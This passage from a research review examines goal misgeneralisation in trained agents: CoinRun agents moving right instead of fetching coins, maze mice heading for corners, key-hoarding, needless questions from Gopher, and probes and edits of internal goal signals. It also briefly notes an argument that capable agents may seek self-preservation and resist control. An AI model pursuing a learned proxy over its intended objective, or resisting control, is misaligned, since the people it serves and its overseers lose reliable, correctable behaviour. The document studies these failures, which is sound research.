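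The script's score is also a reason to be cautious about inferring competence from the agent's behaviour. The script switched randomly between three moves and still got far enough through many levels to run into the coin, so getting to the right in CoinRun does not always take much skill. In one level, the trained agent stayed stuck on the left near some monsters.

Langosco and colleagues found that a small change to the training levels made a large difference. When only 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agents became much better at going for the coin in the test. A rough calculation shows how weak a signal was enough. If an agent that ignores the coin picks it up by accident in 59% of the altered levels and succeeds in all the others, it loses

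0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1% of the available reward. With the coin always at the end, it loses nothing, so training has no reason to correct it. Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement by letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. Those agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

### Right, or to the wall

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level may be heading for the wall there or just moving right. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. This is evidence against a goal of reaching the wall, but it fits both a goal of getting as far right as possible and a habit of moving right. Distinguishing those two would require an obstacle that the agent can pass only by first going left, and neither the random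 coins nor the permeable wall provided one. The CoinRun evidence therefore supports no more than a tendency to move right, with some skill at getting past obstacles.

The experiment also revealed a mismatch between the trained system's two connected networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates help to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues averaged these estimates over 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. In the permeable levels, the estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. If the actor had been seeking the states with the highest estimates, it would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

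The critic had thus learned one proxy, being at the wall, and the actor another, moving right. The critic's estimate is a number inside the system that rises in certain places, but that is not enough to make it the agent's real goal. After training, the actor chooses moves without using the estimate, and here its moves went against it.

### Cheese, keys and chests

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent controlled a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it, the agent went to the corner instead of the cheese.

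This is better evidence of a goal than CoinRun provides. Every maze was new, so no fixed series of moves would lead to the corner, and the mouse might have to go left or down to reach it. Wall-following does not explain the behaviour, because the program that generates the mazes leaves exactly one route between any two squares. A mouse that kept to one wall would eventually pass every square, including the one with the cheese. "Reach the upper right corner" predicts different movements in each maze and is much shorter than a list of them. It remains open whether anything in the network represents the corner, a question that later studies of maze agents examined.

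The proxy also persisted more than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere but continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. Going to the corner is still useful when the cheese is always nearby, whereas a randomly placed coin may be far behind the agent when it reaches the end of the level.

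In a third game, the agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest. Each key worked once, so the number of chests it could open was

min(number of keys, number of chests).

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. With four keys and eight chests, for instance, each additional key lets the agent open another chest, so collecting keys works almost as well as pursuing the right objective. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With eight keys and four chests, only four keys are useful, but the agent usually took a detour to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The detour earned no extra reward and delayed the reward from that chest.

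Langosco and colleagues describe the behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys may be easier to learn about because agents pick up keys more often than they open chests. The clearest hint about what the agent had learned is that it sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the collected keys, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. An agent with the goal of owning more keys could do this if it mistook the display for part of the maze. A habit of approaching anything that looks like a key would produce the same behaviour. To distinguish these explanations, one could put a picture of a key in the maze and see whether the agent keeps returning to it after finding that it cannot be picked up.

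### Felled trees and a needless question

Shah and colleagues' examples include an agent that changed its own circumstances. It earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down on a 10-by-10 grid, and it kept learning without the game ever restarting. The chance that a new tree would appear at each step was

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)),

where n is the number of trees left, up to ten. With nine trees standing, the chance is about 29%, and with one it is about 9%. With none, it is one in a million. The best policy is therefore to stop chopping when trees become scarce.

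At first the agent moved at random and rarely felled a tree, so getting better at chopping always increased its reward. It then usually cleared the whole grid and got almost no reward for a long time. Only later did it learn to stop chopping when six or fewer trees were left. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

Shah and colleagues interpret the earlier behaviour as pursuit of a goal somewhere between chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. But the agent had no experience of scarcity until its own chopping caused it. The clearance can be explained equally well by saying that the agent had learned to approach trees and chop them, without assuming that speed was a goal. It is also doubtful whether the case meets their own condition that a little tuning should be enough for the intended task. The agent could physically chop more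 slowly, but it took a long time to learn when to do so, partly because it had so little to learn from in an empty grid.

The language-model example uses Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer to an arithmetic problem once all the variables were known. It also included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknown letters, in which the computer asked for the value of each letter and then gave the answer. When tested on problems with one or three unknown letters, Gopher asked the right number of questions. When there were no unknown letters, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer only after being told that 6 was 6.

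These results rule out a habit of always asking two questions. They fit the goal that Shah and colleagues propose, to ask the user at least one question before answering. But they fit a habit of asking a question at that point just as well, because a question came directly after the expression in all ten examples. Nothing obstructed the model, and it did not have to find a new way to ask its question. The example shows that the model's behaviour on familiar cases was consistent with more than one rule, which is enough for Shah and colleagues' purposes, but it does not show that the model worked towards asking questions.

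### A policy that gets stuck

The neural networks in these experiments are hard to read, so observers have to infer the rule from the behaviour. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, instead trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks that a person can follow, to control an agent. The agent saw only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it and had to cross a small room to a goal square without stepping into lava. The goal was always in the top right corner, and the lava was always in the same place. The tree's average score was 0.939, almost as high as an ordinary neural network's 0.951.

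The tree contained little more than two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which makes the agent follow the wall, and do not step into lava. These rules were enough to reach the goal in the training room, but the agent got stuck when Marton moved the goal or the lava. Marton calls this goal misgeneralisation and reports that neural-network policies failed in the same way.

Neither of the main definitions of goal misgeneralisation clearly covers this case. Langosco and colleagues would require an objective that predicts the agent's behaviour better than a rule does. Here the tree itself is a short rule, and an objective of reaching some particular place would not explain why the agent stops on the way. Orseau and colleagues' method classified a similar path, which turned at every wall, as that of a device rather than an agent. Shah and colleagues would require the agent to perform some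 other non-trivial task nearly as well as possible, and to be capable of finding the goal square after a little tuning. Keeping beside a wall, which the agent arguably still did well, is close to trivial. When Marton retrained the policy on rooms with random layouts, the new tree detected the goal and moved the agent into it. This shows that this kind of policy can learn the task, but not that the old one needed only a little tuning to do so.

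"A learned habit that stopped working" is a better description, and it leads to the right remedy. The case is still valuable because the tree showed the problem before anyone had tested it in a new room. Researchers needed altered levels to find out that the CoinRun agents were not going for the coin.

### Proxies and misleading features

Shah and colleagues say that one can also view ordinary errors by image classifiers as goal misgeneralisation. In one of their examples, researchers trained a network to tell wolves from huskies, but all the wolves in its training photos were in snow. The network then answered "wolf" whenever there was snow. On this view, its misgeneralised goal was to detect snow.

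A sceptic could object that calling snow detection a goal gives us no new predictions. We can already predict all of the network's answers from the fact that it relies on snow, which appeared with wolves in training, and the network can do nothing with a picture except name the animal. If the same is true of agents, "pursues a proxy" means no more than "relies on a misleading feature".

An agent's competence in a changed environment tells us more than which feature it relies on. If we know that the cheese agent relies on location rather than on cheese, we can predict that it will miss the cheese, but not that it will find its way through a new maze to the corner. It might have wandered about or stopped. If we also know that it goes to the corner competently, we can predict where it will be. The difference between failing competently and failing incompetently also matters for safety. In the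 task with the spheres, an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1, but the one that skilfully followed the wrong partner ended up with a large negative score.

This reply supports the distinction between competent and incompetent failures, but it does not prove that competent failures involve goals, since a flexible set of habits can also keep working in new surroundings. Hadshar concludes that the examples available in 2023 showed only behavioural goal misgeneralisation, because observers could not tell what goal, if any, a system had learned. In an interview that Hadshar quotes, Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, similarly described the term as something of a shorthand and allowed that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic.

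Hadshar also gives the opposing view that the distinction between behavioural and actual goal misgeneralisation may be misplaced, because a sufficiently capable system that acts as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal states. This view is reasonable for deciding whether to switch off a system that is already causing harm. It is less helpful for predicting what a system that failed in one setting will do in another, because a goal and a habit that have produced the same behaviour so far may produce different behaviour there.

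### A smile or a word

A wrong goal is especially hard to distinguish from a missing capability in a classifier. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built the HappyFaces image set around this difficulty. Each image shows a face with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled training images, all the smiling faces are marked "HAPPY" and all the rest are marked "SAD". A classifier can therefore get every training image right by learning the expression, the word or some mixture of the two.

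Now suppose the network receives a smiling face marked "SAD" and answers "sad". Whether it has failed depends on whether the designers wanted it to recognise emotions or read text, and the training data are the same either way. Even if we know that they wanted it to recognise emotions, we cannot tell from the answer whether it can recognise a smile. It may have no usable information about expressions, or it may have that information but base its answer on the word. An agent in a maze can show that a skill has survived by finding a route and getting past obstacles, but the network has no comparable behaviour to observe.

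Shah and colleagues' capability condition suggests giving the network a few correctly labelled images in which face and word conflict, and retraining it briefly. If it learned to sort faces much faster than a new network, it probably had the necessary information already. This would distinguish a network that can recognise smiles from one that cannot, but we would still have no reason to say that the first had been trying to read.

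The HappyFaces task requires a program to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, so the program doesn't have to choose which rule is correct. In addition to the labelled images, it receives unlabelled ones, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or the reverse. Its score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a balanced set of all four combinations. Two classifiers that both read the word would score 100% on words and 50% on faces, an average of 75%, so only scores above that show progress. When the task came out, the best method scored 92.5% with conflicting images making up a tenth of the unlabelled set.

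Once there are two classifiers, a person can look at one image on which they disagree and say which answer was wanted. Armstrong and colleagues call the general approach concept extrapolation, meaning the safe extension of a concept learned in narrow circumstances to wider ones. But a program could solve HappyFaces by grouping the images into four clusters and working out which two match the labelled examples. The task is to find the rules that fit the data, which does not require the classifier to have a goal.

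Armstrong and colleagues later applied the approach to CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward. Their algorithm used the images the agent collected to construct two possible rewards, one for getting to the right and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them using two pictures. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version that maximised the average of both rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary and its developers ran the test, so these figures need independent confirmation.

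They also bear on whether the agent originally failed because it lacked the capability. The extra training lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with the original 200 million, yet afterwards the agent would turn back for a coin that the standard agent ignored. This suggests that the standard agent was close to being able to collect coins, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. A comparison with a new agent given only the same 100,000 steps of training would provide stronger evidence.

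### Leaving something out without pursuing a proxy

A system can leave out a feature because doing so lowers its training loss, even though it pursues no proxy. Suppose a network has to reproduce a row of ten pixels, of which nine are dark (0) and one is bright (1). Its input does not reveal which pixel is bright, and all ten positions are equally likely. Under squared loss, it could do one of the following:

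- **Guess a position.** One time in ten the guess is right and costs nothing. Otherwise it costs 2, because one pixel is wrongly dark and another wrongly bright. The average loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
- **Leave every pixel dark.** Only the bright pixel is wrong, so the loss is always 1.
- **Set every pixel to 0.1.** The bright pixel costs 0.9² = 0.81 and the other nine cost 0.01 each, for a total of 0.9.

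When the position is unknown, the best possible output is a row that is almost uniformly dark, so training pushes the network towards producing one because it minimises the loss. Darkness is not a substitute for the training objective here, although an observer who noticed that the bright spots were missing might say that the network "prefers" dark rows.

The inputs are familiar and the loss is as low as it can be, so this is not goal misgeneralisation. If the designers cared about bright spots, the fault lies in a loss that is lower for a faint blur than for a definite guess, or in an input that lacks the necessary information. Likewise, the absence of people from generated pictures of churches does not show that the model has learned a proxy such as "make empty scenes".

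The distinction between ignoring one thing and pursuing another applies to agents too. Shah and colleagues' invisible coin example supports the claim that the agent ignores the coin. It does not follow that the agent is trying to reach the end of the level, because an agent that ignored the coin could also have stood still if standing still had earned any reward in training.

### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

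People may look for a proxy because they assume that training normally gives a system the objective its designers wrote down, so they think a different objective must explain any departure from it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) call a version of this belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue against it in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They trace it partly to the standard description of reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximise reward.

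Their formal statement concerns a loss L, averaged over the inputs that the system will meet in use. The assumption is that the trained network f̂ achieves the lowest loss of any possible function. If f* is such a best function, the network's shortfall is L(f̂) − L(f*). Maier and colleagues divide it into three errors, using a standard result from statistics:

- **Approximation error:** the architecture may not be able to compute the best function.
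- **Estimation error:** the training data are a limited sample and may differ from the inputs met in use.
- **Optimisation error:** the training procedure may stop before it finds the best weights for the training data.

For example, suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.10, the best network with the chosen architecture would have a loss of 0.12, and the network that best fits the training data would have a loss of 0.20 in use. If training produces a network with a loss of 0.15, the approximation error is 0.02, the estimation error is 0.08 and the optimisation error is −0.05, which add up to the shortfall of 0.05.

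Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, so the assumption fails if any of them is above zero. This is not quite right, because one error can partly offset another. In the example, stopping training early can produce a network that fits the training data less closely but does better in use. Their conclusion that there will always be some images a classifier gets wrong still holds, because the errors would have to cancel exactly for the assumption to be true.

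The CoinRun agent's failure is a case of estimation error. Its policy may have been close to the best possible one for its training levels, but it did badly because those levels did not represent the ones it met later. Maier and colleagues also mention that a system's actions can change the inputs it will meet, a complication the tree-chopping agent illustrates.

The assumption in this exact form is so strong that few people would defend it. A more important belief is that a trained system has the written objective as its goal. This belief does not follow from the formal assumption, and it could be true even if the assumption is false. A lookup table that gave the best answer to every input would satisfy the assumption without having any goal. A chess program that searches for winning moves but sometimes misses one would violate the assumption, but winning would still be its goal. Langosco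 and colleagues conclude more cautiously that training a system on an objective does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective rather than a proxy.

Maier and colleagues also argue that small gaps between what developers want and what a system does can become dangerous under strong optimisation, and that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. This argument also depends on the premise that such systems will increasingly act as agents, and will seek to preserve themselves and resist control because this serves many different objectives. The errors in their formula do not establish that premise, because a shortfall of 0.05 could come from a system that pursues the wrong objective, follows a habit beyond its useful range, or sometimes just gets the answer wrong.

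## What later studies of maze agents found

An agent that keeps going to one object rather than another may have the goal of reaching that object. It may instead have a perceptual habit, such as approaching whatever produces a certain signal in its visual input. Or its choice may be an accident of one training run that another run would not repeat. Several studies of maze agents help separate these explanations, starting from a test in which colour and shape pointed to different objects.

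Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in mazes. The line was placed at random, so the agent could not find it by location, as it could when the cheese was always in the corner. They then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red line in place of the yellow line. In mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The researchers suggested that its behavioural objective was to reach the yellow object.

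### A line that was often invisible

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this test. A program shrinks each picture of the maze from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, so each square in a maze 25 squares wide is only two or three pixels across. The line disappeared completely in about half of 100 sampled levels, and the gem in about a fifth. Objects that remained were one to four coloured pixels. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line.

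Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore consider the original result relatively weak. But a rough calculation suggests that the missing lines do not explain it. If the two objects disappear independently, only the gem is visible in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of mazes. An agent with no preference that goes to whichever object it can see would reach the gem first in all of those mazes, and in half of the 50% where both or neither are visible. That comes to 65%, well short of 89%. An agent that ignored red lines would reach the gem in the 80% of mazes where it is visible and, by luck, in half of the rest, or 90% in total.

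The observed figure is close to the second result. But an agent that ignores red lines may not have detected them as objects, so ignoring them does not show that it chose colour over shape.

### Red, green and blue

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the task. The mazes were always 5 × 5 squares, so that the shapes stayed visible, and had no dead ends, so that the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Training took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. In the main experiments, they trained 100 agents at a time, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the training mazes.

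The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first. An agent heading for a line stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching one object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference. They also recorded how many steps each agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needed about 4 and a randomly moving one about 96, so a loss of skill would be easy to notice.

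Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original test. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred it, while others still went to the gem. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this, because neither line was yellow.

Their explanation starts from how a computer stores colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue one. On a black background, an agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel or the green channel, and training gives it no reason to favour either. The choice only matters in the test:

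| Channel the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible |

When both objects are visible, the line's familiar shape gives it an advantage. So an agent that relies on the green channel will seem to pursue colour in one test and shape in the other, although it uses the same rule in both.

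The first experiments used textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly spread across the channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why red and green lines gave different results. With black backgrounds, the results for the two colours were much more similar.

The explanation also predicts that agents that prefer a green line to a red line should prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They generally did, but the relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had also learned something about shape.

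The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains any signal. They expected no ambiguity, but when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents pursued the line and half the gem. They say they cannot explain this. In other tests, the same agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps treating them as walls. Yellow contains green, so a similar aversion might have kept some agents away from the yellow line, but this is a guess.

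### Whose tendency it is

Agents trained identically except for the random seed ended up with different preferences. Those preferences are accidents if we are describing the training procedure, which did not consistently produce them, but not if we are describing a particular network.

If a trained network reaches the green line first in 80% of 1,000 mazes, it has a stable tendency to do so, even if it learned to use one channel rather than another by chance. That tendency is still a good guide to what the network will do in later mazes.

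The training procedure has a different kind of tendency, measured by how often it produces agents with a given preference across runs. With a yellow training line and textured backgrounds, it usually produces agents that prefer the yellow gem to a red line. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several seeds. With black backgrounds, the procedure produces agents that prefer red lines to green ones about as often as the reverse. It therefore has no overall tendency to favour either colour, even though many of the individual networks favour one.

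Testing one network thoroughly reveals little about how often the same training procedure would produce another like it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found several oddities that each appeared in only one agent. Only one agent, for example, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one run in 500 produces a particular oddity, ten runs have about a 2% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 1,500 runs.

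### Preferences among 24 objects

Testing an agent on a single pair of objects also gives little evidence about whether its choices follow a pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents on many pairs to see whether the agents' training history could predict the results.

The agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes in which reaching a goal object earned 1 point and every other step lost 0.1. The object was black, red or blue, and its shape was a cross, a plus sign, a diamond or a ring. The researchers trained one agent on each of the twelve possible objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object, which produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108. They left out blue in the second stage because it would have mirrored red.

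For the tests, the researchers added the colour green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs of different objects. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if any.

To check whether an agent's choices were coherent, they gave each object a score using the Elo system, which also ranks chess players. The probability of choosing object A over object B is

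1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

where V_A and V_B are the scores. If A is 200 points ahead of B, the agent should choose A about 76% of the time. If B is also 200 points ahead of C, A should beat C about 91% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could not be described this way.

Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the difference was less than 10 percentage points. This figure is an average over almost 300 agents, including a further set trained partly with distractors, objects that earned no reward. The agents' choices were not erratic, even though training had never required them to choose between two unfamiliar objects.

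### How early training persists

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red things, but there were exceptions to this pattern. The agent trained on a red diamond, for example, strongly favoured red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

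Early preferences also survived later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. But when the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method that they call latent policy gradients. Instead of modelling the 4.8 million weights in the network, it gives each agent ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. These determine how much each feature contributes to an object's value v, and the probability of going to a lone object, rather than reaching nothing, is

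e^v / (1 + e^v).

The method simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers until the goal object's value reaches a target. As a simplified example of why history matters, suppose the target is 2, every feature starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn, so any increase is split equally between the goal's colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
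| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, training on the red cross does not reduce the values of blue and diamond. In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. It needs only 1 more point, so the cross shape gets half as much value as it would have without the earlier training.

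The full method estimates a strength for each feature instead of assuming that all features are equally easy to learn. The estimates include 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. They are consistent with the exception above, since red is stronger than diamonds but weaker than crosses. The method also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another.

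The full method's average prediction error, measured by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, was 0.151. Treating every outcome as equally likely gave an error of 0.368. Fitting separate scores to each agent's choices gave 0.092, but this requires testing the agent first. The error rose to 0.204 when the method used only the last stage of training, but only to 0.153 when it used both stages without their order, so what an agent had trained on mattered more than the order.

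In a harder test, the method was fitted only to agents with one stage of training and used to predict the preferences of agents with two. The error was 0.185, about half of what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the preferences follow from training in a regular way.

However, each sequence of training goals had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that using so many similar sequences works much like repeating each one. This argument is reasonable for averages, such as the overall strength of crosses, but less convincing for a single agent, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed could change an agent's preference.

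### Why shape won this time

Agents seemed to favour colour over shape in 2022, but shape over colour in 2026. One likely reason is that Brown and Young's agents could see the shapes clearly. Each maze square in their images was 16 × 16 pixels, whereas an object in the earlier test might be a single pixel, which has a colour but no discernible shape.

Resolution cannot be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line even when the shapes were visible. The choice of colours probably matters too. Yellow uses both the red and green channels, so an agent that cannot detect a red line can still detect a yellow gem through the green channel. Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each used a single channel, and no object was yellow.

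The shapes and the networks also differed, and neither study changed these factors one at a time. Even so, the results are compatible unless we treat them as general claims that maze agents care about colour or about shape, rather than as tendencies under particular conditions.

### Consistent choices without a goal

Brown and Young call the agents' preferences "values" and infer goals from them. But consistent choices can also come from a perceptual habit. A moth that always flew to the brightest lamp would choose consistently among lamps, even if it had no goal of reaching bright places.

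The same could be true of the maze agents. Suppose a network responds more strongly to some objects than to others, and the agent moves towards the object with the stronger response, with some random variation. The Elo formula could fit the agent's choices very well, but the scores would measure visual salience, meaning how strongly the network responds to each object. Salience would explain the finding that crosses count for more than diamonds at least as well as a goal of reaching crosses would.

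The agents had to get round walls in new mazes, not just turn towards an object, which supports the claim that their behaviour was organised around reaching something. This navigation does not show whether an object ranks highly because the agent seeks it as an outcome or because the network detects it easily.

An experimenter could test whether the ranking reflects salience by enlarging the lower-ranked object or making its colour stand out more from the background. If salience explains the ranking, the agent should switch to that object. If the agent still goes to the higher-ranked object whenever it can detect it, salience becomes a less likely explanation.

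A different test would be to deduct points for reaching red crosses. A system that met Kenton and colleagues' counterfactual condition would stop going to them after learning of the change. Brown and Young's trained agents received only a picture of the maze, so they could not learn of the change and would keep going to the crosses.

### Editing the mouse's route

Looking inside a network can provide evidence that its choices alone do not. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was somewhere in a 5 × 5 region in the top right corner of the maze.

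The first analysis covered about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was not in the corner and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "It wants to get to the corner" is a poor description of this agent. Its choices were not random either, because a formula using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would.

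Those distances included the number of steps and the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the routes separated. The straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although it doesn't affect the length of the journey. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates pursuit of it, which looks more like a perceptual trigger than a calculation of costs and benefits. The findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one run.

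Mini and colleagues examined the signals about halfway through the network, which form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers called channels. In 11 of these channels, values were high at the position of the cheese. To test whether the mouse used this information, the researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the separation point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the route mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

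In another experiment, the researchers changed only one of the 32,768 numbers, setting a value in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was easier to redirect to places near its usual path to the top right corner, and it sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Editing all 11 channels instead of one raised the average probability of each step along the direct route to the target from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

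### A signal for cheese and a goal of reaching it

Mini and colleagues say they found internal representations of a goal. Their edits show, as behaviour alone could not, that something inside the network stands for a place and that changing it changes where the mouse goes. This comes close to a goal as the representational account defines it.

But the signal might represent where the cheese is, rather than the aim of getting there. If we made a hungry person believe there was food in the next room, they would go and look, but we would have changed their belief and not their goal. Editing channel 55 may have done the same to the mouse. A mouse with only a habit of approaching cheese would follow a false cheese signal too.

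Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded the network's signals with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, but they found that the subtraction often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting cheese. Adding the difference did not make the mouse more likely to go for it. An edit that changed how the mouse responded to cheese, while leaving the network's detection of cheese intact, would be clearer evidence of a goal.

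The researchers could also make the mouse more likely to go to the top right. They measured how the network's signals differed between a maze and a version whose reachable corner was higher up, then added that difference to the signals. Subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. They could combine this edit with one that weakened the pursuit of cheese, without the two interfering with each other.

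Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. One could instead describe a single goal that gives some value to both the cheese and the corner, and more to whichever is closer. This would explain why the number of steps matters. It would not easily explain the effect of straight-line distance unless that distance were written into the goal, which would then start to resemble a list of what the mouse does. It is simpler to describe two tendencies, one to approach the cheese and one to approach the corner, each stronger under certain conditions. Whether these count as goals depends on one's account of goals, but they predict the mouse's behaviour better than either "it wants the cheese" or "it wants the corner".

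### Probes for goal-directedness

Mini and colleagues knew which object to look for. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to detect goal-directedness without specifying a goal. They compare how likely a policy would be if someone had chosen it to do well on a random reward with how likely it would be if someone had picked it at random. When both origins are equally common, the ratio is

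G = p / (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the policy came from a reward. A classifier estimates p from examples of both kinds. If p is 0.8, for instance, G is 4.

Researchers tested a classifier on 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, one of which always left the agent where it was. They solved half of the problems and assigned random policies to the rest. The most useful feature for telling the two groups apart was whether a policy stayed put, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies that seek reward tend to keep moving until they reach a state worth staying in. But a policy with a fixed habit of moving on would also keep moving, so the classifier could misclassify it as goal-seeking.

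Xu and Rivera also trained a probe, a classifier that takes a network's internal signals as input, on versions of the language model Llama-2-7B. Some had received further training on mathematics problems with a loss that covered every token (a word or part of a word), and others with a loss that covered one random token per text. They treat the sparser loss as analogous to an agent's occasional reward, which should favour planning ahead. When they tested the probe on models trained with a different set of problems, it ranked them correctly by how sparse the loss had been.

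They call the results preliminary. The probe detected a lasting trace of the training method, but it is doubtful that the trace is goal-directedness. A model scored on one token per text also receives much less information from each example, and the probe may have detected the effects of that difference. Nobody had shown independently that the sparsely trained models pursued goals more than the others did.

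Rajcic and Søgaard raise more general doubts about probes. Two systems may pursue the same goal through different internal processes, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A system may also have no stored goal for a probe to find. They cite a study of mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task rather than a particular destination.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether networks encode goals directly. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. The experiment does not establish this. Their probes used a network's raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's used the signals in a running network, and networks with very different weights can behave identically.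 The weights determine everything a network does, so they must have contained the information about the task, even if these probes could not extract it. Sorting points into two groups is also not a goal on most accounts.

Their remaining objection is that what a system is looking for may depend partly on its surroundings. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. As long as cheese is the only yellow thing around, the mouse's behaviour won't reveal the difference, and a probe trained there could label the signal "cheese" and be right every time. The edits to channel 55 don't settle the question either, because a number that steers the mouse to a place could stand for cheese or anything of the same colour. Reading the channel with a cheese-coloured gem in the maze would help to show which it stands for.

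## Why behaviour may not show which goal a system has

Even if everyone agrees that a system has a goal, its behaviour may not show which one, because different goals can lead to the same actions. Testing the system in more situations removes some of these ambiguities, but others would remain even if an observer knew what it would do in every possible situation.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

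Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and searches for a reward that it maximises, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy that earns as much of it as possible. "Reward" here means whatever the agent pursues, which may differ from the reward its designers used in training. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that when an agent acts optimally, a large set of rewards can fit its behaviour, a difficulty they call degeneracy.

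Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test. A reward R fits a policy π if, for every action a,

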